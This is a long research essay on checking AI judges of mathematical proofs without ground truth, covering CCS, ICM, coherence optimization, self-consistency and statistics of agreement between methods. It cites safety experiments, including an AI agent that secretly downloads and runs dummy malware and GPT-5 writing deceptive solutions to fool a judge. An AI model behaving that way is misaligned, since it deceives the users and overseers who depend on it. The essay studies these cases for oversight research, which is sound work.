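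A subtler experiment is more relevant to the institute, since nobody would add "Banana" to real data. The prompt described a character called Alice who classifies texts by topic. She is right about every topic except companies, where she deliberately answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. Testing one of these probes on labelled texts about animals and films would not have revealed the problem.

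How easily this happens depends on the model. The company prompt had little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions. In a related experiment, where the prompt gave Alice's opinion of each film review, the model's probes tracked her opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes in that experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, and not a representation of Alice's beliefs. But a probe trained on true labels did well in all of these experiments, so the models contained the information needed to identify correct answers, and the label-free methods had found something else.

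They expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. A model that predicts human text benefits from representing what various people believe, and a person's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another. Adding more consistency rules would eliminate "Banana" but not the beliefs of a sensible person who is mistaken. For the institute's purposes, that person is much like a careful reader facing a proof that is too hard.

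### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS and try to meet it with a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), is the search for mutually consistent labels described earlier. It gives a set D of labelled examples the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D), with P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels, computed by summing the log probability the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, and α is a weight that usually starts at 50. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

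Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 are a complement pair, and so are 3 and 4. Only four of the sixteen ways to label the four statements true or false have exactly one true statement in each pair. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities, so the ones below are invented to show the arithmetic.

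| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | 50 · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| false, false, false, false | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

I(D) is 4 in the last row because the formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders. Among the labellings without contradictions, the intended one scores highest. Labelling honesty as harmless and correct code as harmful follows no obvious concept, so the model predicts those labels poorly from one another. Reversing all the intended labels is just as logically consistent as the intended labelling and does follow a concept, "more harmful". It scores lower only because the model, having read the word "harmless", assigns the intended labels higher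 probability.

With these numbers, calling everything false scores highest, because a label that never changes is easy to predict. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem and made the search repair contradictions as well as penalize them. When they removed the consistency rule, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Removing it did only moderate harm on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success.

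Models trained on ICM's labels were almost as accurate as models trained on true labels. At judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, they were 77.0 percent accurate, compared with 78.1 percent for true labels. The figures were 90.9 and 92.0 percent on TruthfulQA, and 79.7 and 80.5 percent on the blog posts, where people were 60 percent accurate. On Alpaca, ICM's labels led to 68.0 percent accuracy and human labels to 65.5 percent. CCS was only 67.0 percent accurate on GSM8K, 63.0 percent on TruthfulQA and 53.0 percent on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues used the true answers to pick its best layer and direction.

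In one of their control experiments, models did better with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors also make sense to the model, and errors of that sort are the least likely to show up as contradictions.

ICM's failure on the poems about the sun shows that neither part of the score can make up for a concept that is not salient. The consistency check, which rules out preferring both A to B and B to A, is as easy to pass on this task as on any other.

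### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined in January 2026 how much of ICM's performance depended on its elaborate search, and found that simple methods came close to it. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label scored within one point of showing it several correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K and Alpaca, training the model on its own answers after removing contradictions, and repeating this as training went on, nearly matched training on true labels. The model seems to need little more than a reminder of the task to do well on these datasets, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a method could find a concept that is hard to pick out. Using far more labels also improved scores by about ten points when the labels were true, but mostly didn't help the simple methods.

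They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA may have leaked the true labels. As they describe it, the rule gives two answers to the same question the same label exactly when their true labels match. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. All the proposed answers have the same true label, so the method must label them all true or all false. If the model can identify one as wrong, the method also labels the rest correctly, including any the model could not have judged by itself. The institute could not build such a rule without knowing which of its solutions were sound.

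When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM itself on Alpaca, with settings that the original researchers had confirmed, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65 percent and then fell to about 60. Other researchers told them they had similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given a respectable result, but they could identify the peak only because they had the true labels, which the institute would not have.

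### Checks that the training has used up

A consistency rule, like a set of labels, is of little use for testing a judge it helped to train. A CCS probe satisfies the negation rule because training penalized violations, and it would do so whether it detected soundness, persuasiveness or the word "Banana". ICM's search repairs contradictions between labels, so few remain.

The institute could hold back some kinds of check, as it holds back some of its labels. A small experiment by Fluri and colleagues supports this. They told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Serious failures of negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. Failures on rewordings rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, and failures of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8 to 68.6 percent, a change they do not consider significant. A tester with only the negation results would have concluded that the model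 had become more coherent, but the checks left out of the prompt showed no improvement.

### Coherence as a prior

There is a serious reply to all this. Farquhar and colleagues showed that consistency permits almost any concept, but a method that measures coherence with a pretrained model does not treat all the permitted concepts alike. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as

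χ = Σ log₂ P(answerₙ | the answers before it),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative that conditions each answer on all the others. With the sign reversed, χ is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's expectations. A set with probability 0.3 takes 1.74 bits and one with probability 0.175 takes 2.51. Seeking coherence therefore means preferring answers that the model can describe briefly, which is a standard way to stop a learner from adopting needlessly complicated hypotheses.

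On this view, the supervision comes from the text the model learned from. Labels that depend on whether a question has an even number of words satisfy CCS perfectly, but a language model would predict them poorly, so their coherence is low. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that penalize long descriptions, a certain guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's prior is closest to the process that produces the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model provides the closest prior available.

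They note that a method with the best guaranteed minimum need not be the most accurate in practice, that the theorem's proof concerns very unlucky cases, and that they have not compared coherence with other penalties under equal conditions. The theorem also assumes some labelled examples. They say the method would not settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory, because that would conflict with what the model has learned. They leave open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out one best set of answers.

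This seems right about conspiracy theories but is much less reassuring about research mathematics. The texts a model learns from contain abundant evidence against a flat Earth, but no verdict on a proof that nobody had written yet, and the people who wrote them accepted arguments that convinced them. Expectations formed from such text could easily match whether a proof would convince a careful reader as closely as whether it is sound.

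Qiu and colleagues tested persuasiveness directly in one experiment, and the result favours coherence. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to applied mathematics problems and also wrong solutions designed to convince. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then judged them. When asked directly, it gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities. The researchers then measured how much more probable the solutions to about five related problems became when the model evaluated them together rather than separately. The honest solutions gained more, probably because a deceptive argument has to avoid truths that would expose it and so fits poorly with the solutions to related problems.

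This is the most hopeful result in the section for the institute, but GPT-5 had instructions to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would detect errors that arise naturally. An honest mistake based on a common misconception might be very consistent with related answers. Qiu and colleagues go too far when they add that making answers plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful, because an intelligent person's mistaken beliefs are also plausible in that way.

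Pursuing coherence for too long can also reduce accuracy. In another of their experiments, a one-billion-parameter model revised its answers to 100 grade-school problems over 40 rounds. Its accuracy rose from 24.9 percent at the start to 35.6 percent at the end, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent. Part of that gap is luck, because picking the best of 40 noisy rounds inflates the score. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early to avoid the decline, but note that this requires measuring accuracy. The institute would face the same problem as with ICM.

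### Asking the same question many times

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly. The answers vary because the model generates text partly at random, and many developers treat the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this practice on 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate course, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

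Agreement was positively but weakly correlated with correctness in every comparison, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48 percent of the time overall, and only 52 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed (95 percent interval 44 to 60).

Taking more samples would have made little difference. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the same data and found that 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers is what we would expect if each question had its own tempting wrong option. The order of the options is also part of the explanation. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in only 56 percent of cases. A few of the questions may also have faulty answer keys,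 which would make the model look worse than it is.

GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025 and is well behind current models, so the 48 percent is not a good estimate of their error rate. Ding also ran a small check on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. The answers reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions, and the model was wrong on 36 percent of those.

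Models that reason at length before answering, as most leading ones now do, make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two models without changing anything else and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons. On one set of ten-option questions, the larger model's wrong answers matched 59 percent of the time without reasoning and 77 percent with it. If the institute's judge reasons before it marks a solution, it will probably make fewer errors, but asking it again will be less likely to reveal the ones it does make.

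## When agreement between two methods is evidence

Asking one judge the same question again mostly reproduces its mistakes, so an obvious next step is to ask a different judge. The institute can make two. It can train one on the labelled school-level solutions, derive the other from the unlabelled research-level ones, and compare their marks. If the judges agree about 900 of the 1,000 research-level solutions, it is tempting to conclude that both are marking by soundness. The argument goes roughly as follows:

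1. The two routes use different information.
2. If either route had missed soundness, the two would probably have missed it differently, and the judges would often disagree.
3. The judges rarely disagree.

Therefore, both routes probably found soundness.

Premise 1 is true of the training data, since no example appears in both the easy set and the hard set. But both routes start from the same base model, which supplies nearly all of their mathematical knowledge. The teachers who wrote the labels and the mathematicians whose writing the model learned from also share a tendency to accept arguments that convince them. Using two different base models would be better, though not by much if both had learned from the same text.

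Premise 2 is the main weakness, because the rival concept a route picks when it goes wrong depends on salience. The premise would be fairly safe if the pick were random and there were many rivals. With ten equally likely rivals, two routes that both went wrong would pick the same one only a tenth of the time. But a label-free method such as that of Wen and colleagues will tend to find whichever concept is most salient among the research-level solutions, and the easy-label route will tend to find the most salient concept that also fits the school-level labels. If the most salient concept is neat typesetting, the labels rule it out and the two judges use different concepts, but if it is persuasiveness, which fits the labels, both judges use it.

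Premise 2 is therefore plausible only for rivals that do badly on easy examples. Comparing two separately trained judges rules out much the same rivals as the hybrid of Canavan and colleagues, which used easy labels to weight label-free probes, and it does not rule out persuasiveness.

### Agreement by chance

Premise 3 also needs care, because two methods can agree about nearly everything while having nothing in common. Suppose two methods each flag 1 percent of computer commands as malicious, and each picks its commands at random. They agree on

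0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802,

or 98 percent of the commands. Rare positives are normal in this kind of work. Canavan and colleagues expect most of the available examples to be benign when the task is to find malicious code.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A is the observed rate of agreement, and E is the rate expected from two unrelated methods that answer "yes" as often as these do. Kappa is 0 for the random flaggers and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose each method flags 100 of 10,000 commands. By chance, they would both flag about one command. If they flag 60 of the same commands, their agreement is 99.2 percent, which is close to the 98 percent expected by chance, but kappa is 0.60.

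The institute does not know how many of its solutions are sound, so it cannot tell in advance what rate of agreement would count as evidence. Two lenient judges that each accept 90 percent of the solutions for unrelated reasons would agree on about 82 percent of them.

### More agreement can be weaker evidence

Kappa removes the agreement that comes from base rates, but it does not remove the agreement that comes from shared mistakes. Consider a balanced task, in which half the solutions are sound, and two judges with accuracies a = 0.8 and b = 0.7. Let c be the share of solutions that both judges get wrong. At least one judge is wrong about (1 − a) + (1 − b) − c of the solutions, so both are right about the remaining a + b − 1 + c. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so whenever both judges are wrong, they also agree. This gives

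agreement A = a + b − 1 + 2c,

share correct where they agree = (a + b − 1 + c) / A = ½ + (a + b − 1) / 2A.

The value of c depends on the error correlation ρ, which measures how strongly the judges tend to be wrong about the same solutions:

c = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and c is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With ρ = 0.4, c rises to 0.133. It cannot exceed 0.2, the better judge's error rate. The kappa values below assume that each judge accepts half the solutions.

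| How the errors overlap | Both wrong, per 1,000 | Agreement | Kappa | Correct where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Independently (ρ = 0) | 60 | 62% | 0.24 | 90% |
| Moderately (ρ = 0.4) | 133 | 77% | 0.53 | 83% |
| As much as possible (ρ ≈ 0.76) | 200 | 90% | 0.80 | 78% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row. As their errors overlap more, they agree more often, but the answers they agree on are less often correct. In the top row, every answer they agree on is correct, even though their rate of agreement looks like pure chance.

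In the bottom row, the shared answers are right 78 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the better judge alone, so learning that the weaker judge agrees should make the institute trust the better judge's answer slightly less. With these accuracies, this happens whenever the error correlation is above about 0.58. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes similar cases, including an invented murder inquiry. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood. Among the other suspects, both figures are 40 percent. Finding a blond hair at the scene is therefore evidence that the murderer is from La Jolla, and so is finding type A blood. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others, so finding both is evidence that the murderer is not from La Jolla.

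All this assumes that the judges' accuracies are fixed. If they can vary, high agreement may be a good sign, because accurate judges agree often. Two judges with independent errors, each 86.5 percent accurate, would also agree on about 77 percent of the solutions, and they would be right on about 98 percent of those. The institute would see 77 percent agreement in either case. A later section covers when such cases can be distinguished from the answers alone.

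### Agreement about the concept

The institute also wants to know which concept its judges are using. Suppose that before comparing them, it assigns a 50 percent chance to both judging by soundness, 20 percent to both judging by the same rival concept, and 30 percent to their using different concepts. Two judges with the same concept would very probably agree at a high rate, whatever the concept, and two with different concepts probably would not. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

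| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of high agreement | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge by soundness | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.70 |
| Both judge by one rival | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.28 |
| They use different concepts | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. High agreement almost rules out the hypothesis that the judges use different concepts. The other two hypotheses become more likely by the same factor, so the odds of soundness against a shared rival stay at five to two.

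The possibility of a shared rival makes high agreement much weaker evidence that both judges found soundness. If the institute could rule out a shared rival beforehand, high agreement would be 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely when both judges had found soundness as when they had not. With the possibility included, the chance of high agreement when they have not both found soundness is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, and the ratio drops to 0.90 / 0.39 = 2.3.

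It may also be too generous to assume that both kinds of shared concept produce equal agreement. A model can probably judge whether a research-level proof would convince a careful reader more easily than whether it is sound. Two soundness judges would then make more mistakes, often different ones, and so agree less than two persuasion judges. If the soundness judges' chance of high agreement were 0.6, agreement would lower the odds in favor of soundness from 5:2 to 5:3. Near-perfect agreement about very difficult proofs should therefore make the institute a little suspicious.

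Low agreement would be easier to interpret. Given the figures in the table, the probability that the judges are using different concepts would rise from 30 to 80 percent. One of them might still be using soundness, but the institute would know that it could not rely on both.

### How independent the two methods have to be

Wittgenstein compared checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline, as Hauptli relates in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. His point was that justification has to appeal to something independent. The two methods are perhaps more like two newspapers with different editors that both print a report from the same agency, so comparing them would catch an editor's mistake but not a mistake in the agency's report.

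A second copy of the same paper has some use, since it would reveal a misprint in the first. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a classic article on psychological testing, call this kind of agreement reliability. They define reliability as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, whereas validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. They place the two on a continuum because independence is a matter of degree. Ten judges trained on the same labels with different random seeds are near the reliability end. A label-free judge and an easy-label judge are closer to the validity end, but still well short of it because they share a base model.

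How much a component shared by two methods matters depends on what it is. Stegenga and Menon recount the history of the mesosome, a structure that biologists reported in several species of bacteria during the 1950s and 1960s, using both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists later concluded that the sample preparation, which both kinds of microscopy shared, had created the structure.

Methods that share a step can still reach a correct conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. All six relied on the same purification method. Critics reasonably objected that a little protein might have remained in the purified substance and caused the transformation, but the conclusion was correct.

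Stegenga and Menon require that two methods share no assumptions that are in doubt. They think any two real methods will share something, and that sharing a well-established assumption, such as the theory of optics, does no harm. By this standard, the institute's judges can share some things, such as computer hardware, but their shared base model is a problem because it is in doubt whether soundness is the property that this model picks out among research-level solutions.

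Stegenga and Menon also give a condition under which two findings are sure to support a claim more than either does alone. Each finding must favour the claim, and the findings must be independent of each other both if the claim is true and if it is false. Their likelihood ratios can then be multiplied. In the balanced example, the better judge's verdict of "sound" is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely for a sound solution as for an unsound one, and the other judge's is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as likely. Multiplying these gives odds of 9.33 to 1, which is the 90 percent in the table. Stegenga and Menon concede that experimenters can seldom know that the condition holds.

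Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, raise a different doubt about the value of independence. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent, and each instrument has only a 20 percent chance of being reliable. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability to 80 percent, while one positive report from each of two independent instruments raises it only to 77 percent. This is because they model an unreliable instrument as one that answers at random. A random instrument would probably not give two positive reports, since it gives them only a fifth of the time in the example. The repetition is therefore evidence that the instrument works.

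But the studies of repeated sampling showed that a model that is wrong is often wrong in the same way each time, and a persuasion judge would accept the same polished but unsound proof on every run. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead model an unreliable source as biased, so that it always gives positive reports or always gives negative ones. Under this assumption, two sources whose reliability is fully independent always give more support than two whose reliability is fully shared. Between these extremes, however, some increases in independence reduce the support, even when the sources are probably reliable. They therefore call the value of variety an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

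In their model, a run of favourable results can also make a hypothesis less probable. In one example, a source is 75 percent likely to be reliable, and a positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50 to 79 percent. A second positive report from the same source, about a different prediction of the hypothesis, lowers it to 67 percent. Each prediction had only a one-in-three chance of coming true even if the hypothesis was correct, so after two positive reports it is more likely that the source always reports success. The institute should react in the same way if its judges accept a long series of solutions to problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

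Neither model fits a rival concept very well. A persuasion judge is right about most solutions and wrong about one kind, so it looks more reliable than a source that always gives the same answer. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) comes closer because it considers sources whose bias does not determine every report.

A more modest case for using two methods does not require them to be independent. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois combined several methods because he was unsure which to trust, and *Vindicating methodological triangulation* defends this practice against the view that a researcher should choose one method. The balanced example supports this defence. An institute that could not tell which judge was better and picked one at random would be right 75 percent of the time on average. On the solutions where the judges agree, it would be right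 at least 78 percent of the time, however much the judges' errors overlapped. More generally, if two judges' average accuracy is above one half, their shared answers are at least as accurate as that average.

The gain applies only where the judges agree. Trpin's *Against methodological gambling* recommends withholding judgement when methods conflict, which for the institute would mean sending the solutions its judges disagree on to experts. But doing better than a random choice between two judges is a low standard that two persuasion judges could also meet.

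### Measuring the rival as well

Campbell and Fiske's more useful idea for this problem is that a test needs more than agreement between different methods, which they call convergent validity. It also needs discriminant validity, which means that it must not agree too closely with tests of other things. In one of their examples, three of the five subtests in an early test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with three subtests of ordinary mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. There was no sign that the test measured anything separate from mental alertness.

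Two tests can correlate highly because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method, and researchers who measure only one trait cannot tell which. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to compare all the correlations. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the 0.74 correlation probably came from the children's general opinions of one another rather than from a link between courtesy and honesty.

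The institute could do the same with soundness and persuasiveness. Persuasiveness is a convenient rival to soundness because careful readers can measure it on research-level solutions by reporting whether each one convinced them, without knowing which ones are sound. The institute could train one persuasion judge by the easy-label route, using such reports on school-level solutions, and get another by the label-free route, using a description that asks for persuasiveness. It would then have four judges and could check the two persuasion judges against readers' reports on a sample of research-level solutions. The correlations below are invented.

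| Scores compared on the research-level solutions | Encouraging result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness by one route, soundness by the other | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Soundness by one route, persuasiveness by the other | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Soundness and persuasiveness by the same route | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The two soundness judges agree with each other equally well in both columns. In the encouraging column, they agree with each other much more than either does with a persuasion judge, so they share something beyond persuasiveness. In the worrying column, the institute has no evidence that its soundness judges measure anything separate from persuasiveness.

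The worrying column would not prove that the two methods are measuring persuasiveness, because soundness and persuasiveness tend to go together. If nearly every convincing solution in the pile were also sound, perfect judges of soundness would produce similar numbers. The encouraging column would not rule out that the methods are measuring some other property the institute had not thought to measure. But the comparison can reveal a problem that the 0.80 alone would not. It also requires little besides the readers' time, since nobody has to establish whether a research-level solution is sound.

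### Ruling out rivals one at a time

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that searching for the right kind of independence is a mistake. Its main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He suspected that the motion was peculiar to that plant, so he tried the pollen of other plants, and it jiggled too. So did inorganic material, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the remaining explanation was that the liquid's molecules were pushing the particles.

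These experiments were far from independent, because most of the apparatus stayed the same and a fault in one would have been a good reason to distrust the others. They were persuasive because each changed the one thing that some rival explanation depended on. According to Schupbach, a new method adds useful variety if the favoured hypothesis predicts that the result will appear again and a rival that has not yet been ruled out predicts that it will not.

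By this standard, running both routes is a good test of only some rival explanations. If the label-free judge were marking by typesetting, we would expect it to disagree with a judge trained on the teachers' labels, so agreement is evidence against that explanation. But we would expect two judges that both marked by persuasiveness to agree, even if the routes differed in many other ways, so agreement is not evidence that they are marking by something else.

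Schupbach also works out how much a hypothesis gains when a rival falls. Suppose the hypotheses exclude one another and a new result is almost certain under the favoured hypothesis and almost impossible under the rival. The probability of the favoured hypothesis then grows by a factor of at least

(h + r + o) / (h + o),

where h, r and o are the products of prior probability and fit with the earlier evidence for the favoured hypothesis, the rival and everything else. In the table of concepts, these were 0.450, 0.180 and 0.015. Ruling out the shared rival would multiply the probability of soundness by at least 0.645 / 0.465 = 1.39 and so raise it from 0.70 to about 0.97. The institute gains most by eliminating a rival that was plausible to begin with and fits the evidence well, and after two routes have agreed, that is the shared rival.

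For example, the institute could rewrite every solution as a bare list of steps, removing confident phrasing and reassuring detail but leaving the mathematics unchanged, and then run both judges again. If the marks mostly stayed the same, that would be evidence against the judges relying on presentation. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.9 if the judges use soundness and 0.1 if they use persuasive presentation. The odds in favor of soundness would then rise from 5:2 to 45:2, a shift that agreement between the two routes could not produce.

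Some persuasive solutions would stay persuasive after being rewritten as lists. The unsound First Proof solution that cited a non-existent lemma would be about as convincing as a list, because the reader's trust in the citation does not depend on the prose. A judge that marked solutions by whether they would convince a reader who trusts the citations would therefore pass. The institute would need another test, such as asking both judges to mark the solution again after someone has looked up the lemma. Ruling out rival explanations can be slow. Brown's successors took almost 80 years to work through theirs, even though they could see whether the particles were still moving.

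## Whether the two routes make the same mistakes

The more often the institute's two judges make the same mistakes, the less weight it should give to their agreement. Experiments on real models only partly show how often this happens, but the results are discouraging for two routes that start from the same base model.

### What the routes share

The two routes learn from different examples but share almost everything else, most importantly the base model. Besides leading both routes to the same salient rival, as described earlier, the base model limits what either judge can know. If it has learned a false lemma, a judge that really does mark by soundness will accept a proof that relies on that lemma, and a second soundness judge from the same model probably will too. The judges then agree on a false claim even though both routes found the right concept.

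The judges also usually read each solution with the same instructions around it. When Canavan and colleagues tested methods on mathematics, the text around each claim ended with "I think this claim is", and every method used the model's response at that point. That wording arguably elicits the writer's opinion more than the truth. In the test on malicious computer commands, the model was instructed to treat any decoding as suspicious, even if the assigned task required it, so either route could give a bad mark to a harmless sequence that decodes a file. The institute could reduce this kind of dependence with little effort by having two people write the two task descriptions without consulting each other.

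Researchers' technical choices can also make the two routes less independent. Canavan and colleagues used a single layer of the network for all their probes, the one where CCS had performed best on ordinary grade-school problems. They needed the correct answers to find that layer, and the choice affected both the easy-label probe and the label-free ones.

They also used the correct answers to decide which end of a label-free probe's scale meant "true". An institute without those answers might choose the direction that better matches its easy-label judge, which would inflate agreement. Suppose the two judges agree about 300 of the 1,000 solutions. Reversing all of one judge's marks raises that to 700, so agreement can never fall below 50 percent when the direction is chosen this way. Setting the direction with the school-level labels has a similar effect, because the easy-label judge has learned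 to fit those labels. Stopping a label-free search when its results best match the school-level labels also has this effect.

### Running both routes on difficult cases

Canavan and colleagues ran both routes on tasks designed to make them fail. They used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (2024) and had every method judge claims without written reasoning. The easy-label route was the probe trained on number comparisons. The label-free methods included CCS, principal component analysis (PCA) and bootstrapped prompting. PCA finds the direction along which the difference between the activations for "true" and "false" varies most across examples. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, then uses its own labels as worked examples to label again, over several rounds.

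In one test, the researchers showed the 8-billion-parameter model two solutions to a grade-school problem, one right and one wrong, and gave one of the two, chosen at random, an irrelevant distinguishing feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor who had reached the same answer. In another, the solution had extra punctuation, and in a third, it was in the past or future tense. The professor's agreement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy with the punctuation and within 2 points with the change of tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features to the model, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' results with Alice's opinions.

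An overall loss of 10 points hides a larger loss on the problems the professor gets wrong, because the professor is right about half the time. Suppose two judges are each 90 percent accurate when the professor is right and 50 percent accurate when the professor is wrong, or 70 percent overall, and their errors are otherwise independent. When the professor is right, they agree on 82 percent of problems, and 99 percent of their shared answers are correct. When the professor is wrong, they agree on 50 percent of problems, and only half of their shared answers are correct. People could separate these two groups of problems if they knew that the professor mattered, but with a cue they had not noticed, they would see only the overall agreement rate of 66 percent.

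Both routes failed most clearly on LIAR, a collection of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt was about leaning, and every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still did so when the prompt was about factual correctness.

The easy-label probe was among those that failed, although it was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its labels are very unlikely to have taught it to sort by politics. More likely, the direction that separates true from false statements about numbers in this model also partly separates left-wing from right-wing statements. The labels could not rule this out, because the training statements had no political content. Similarly, the institute's school-level solutions could not rule out a preference for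 fashionable research techniques, because schoolwork doesn't use them.

A test on online comments had a similar result. The question in the prompt was whether each comment was sexually explicit, but for every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

### When only one route has a problem

The two routes gave different results when the hard set contained too few examples of one kind. Canavan and colleagues took 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands from experiments in which an AI system either did its assigned task honestly or secretly downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. They set the share of safe sequences in the training set to 50, 99 or 100 percent.

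When 99 or 100 percent of the sequences in the unlabelled training set were safe, the easy-label probe on the larger model reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. This makes sense because a label-free method searches for a feature that divides its training examples, and with almost no malicious sequences, that feature has to be something other than maliciousness. The easy-label probe did not use that training set. The label-free methods also did poorly with balanced data, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute partly to salient features such as length.

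The 0.87 may overstate how well the easy-label route worked. A weaker AI model had written at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A judge that responded to the weaker model's style would therefore have looked better at spotting malice than it was. The easy-label route also lost its advantage on the smaller model, where its probe reached 0.67 and CCS reached 0.75 after training on balanced data.

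An unbalanced hard set does not always do harm. On grade-school mathematics, CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set, but those trained only on correct solutions did much worse. The researchers were surprised that the probes trained only on incorrect solutions did so well. If every solution is incorrect, every text ending in "true" is false and every text ending in "false" is true, so subtracting the average effect of the final word should also remove the information about truth. The institute doesn't know how many of its solutions are correct, so it can't predict whether imbalance will harm its label-free judge.

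### Questions without answers

Methods on both routes were overconfident in the test that mixed mathematics with political opinions. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but relative confidence, which would approach 1 for a good method, stayed below 0.6 for every method.

The reasons differed. CCS mostly learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, whereas bootstrapped prompting favored liberal answers. These two methods would probably disagree about many of the political claims, which would be a useful hint that the claims had no clear answer. Two methods that both favored liberal answers would give the same confident answers to questions on which neither could be right. The institute would face the same problem with a solution that depends on an unpublished manuscript.

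### Combining the routes

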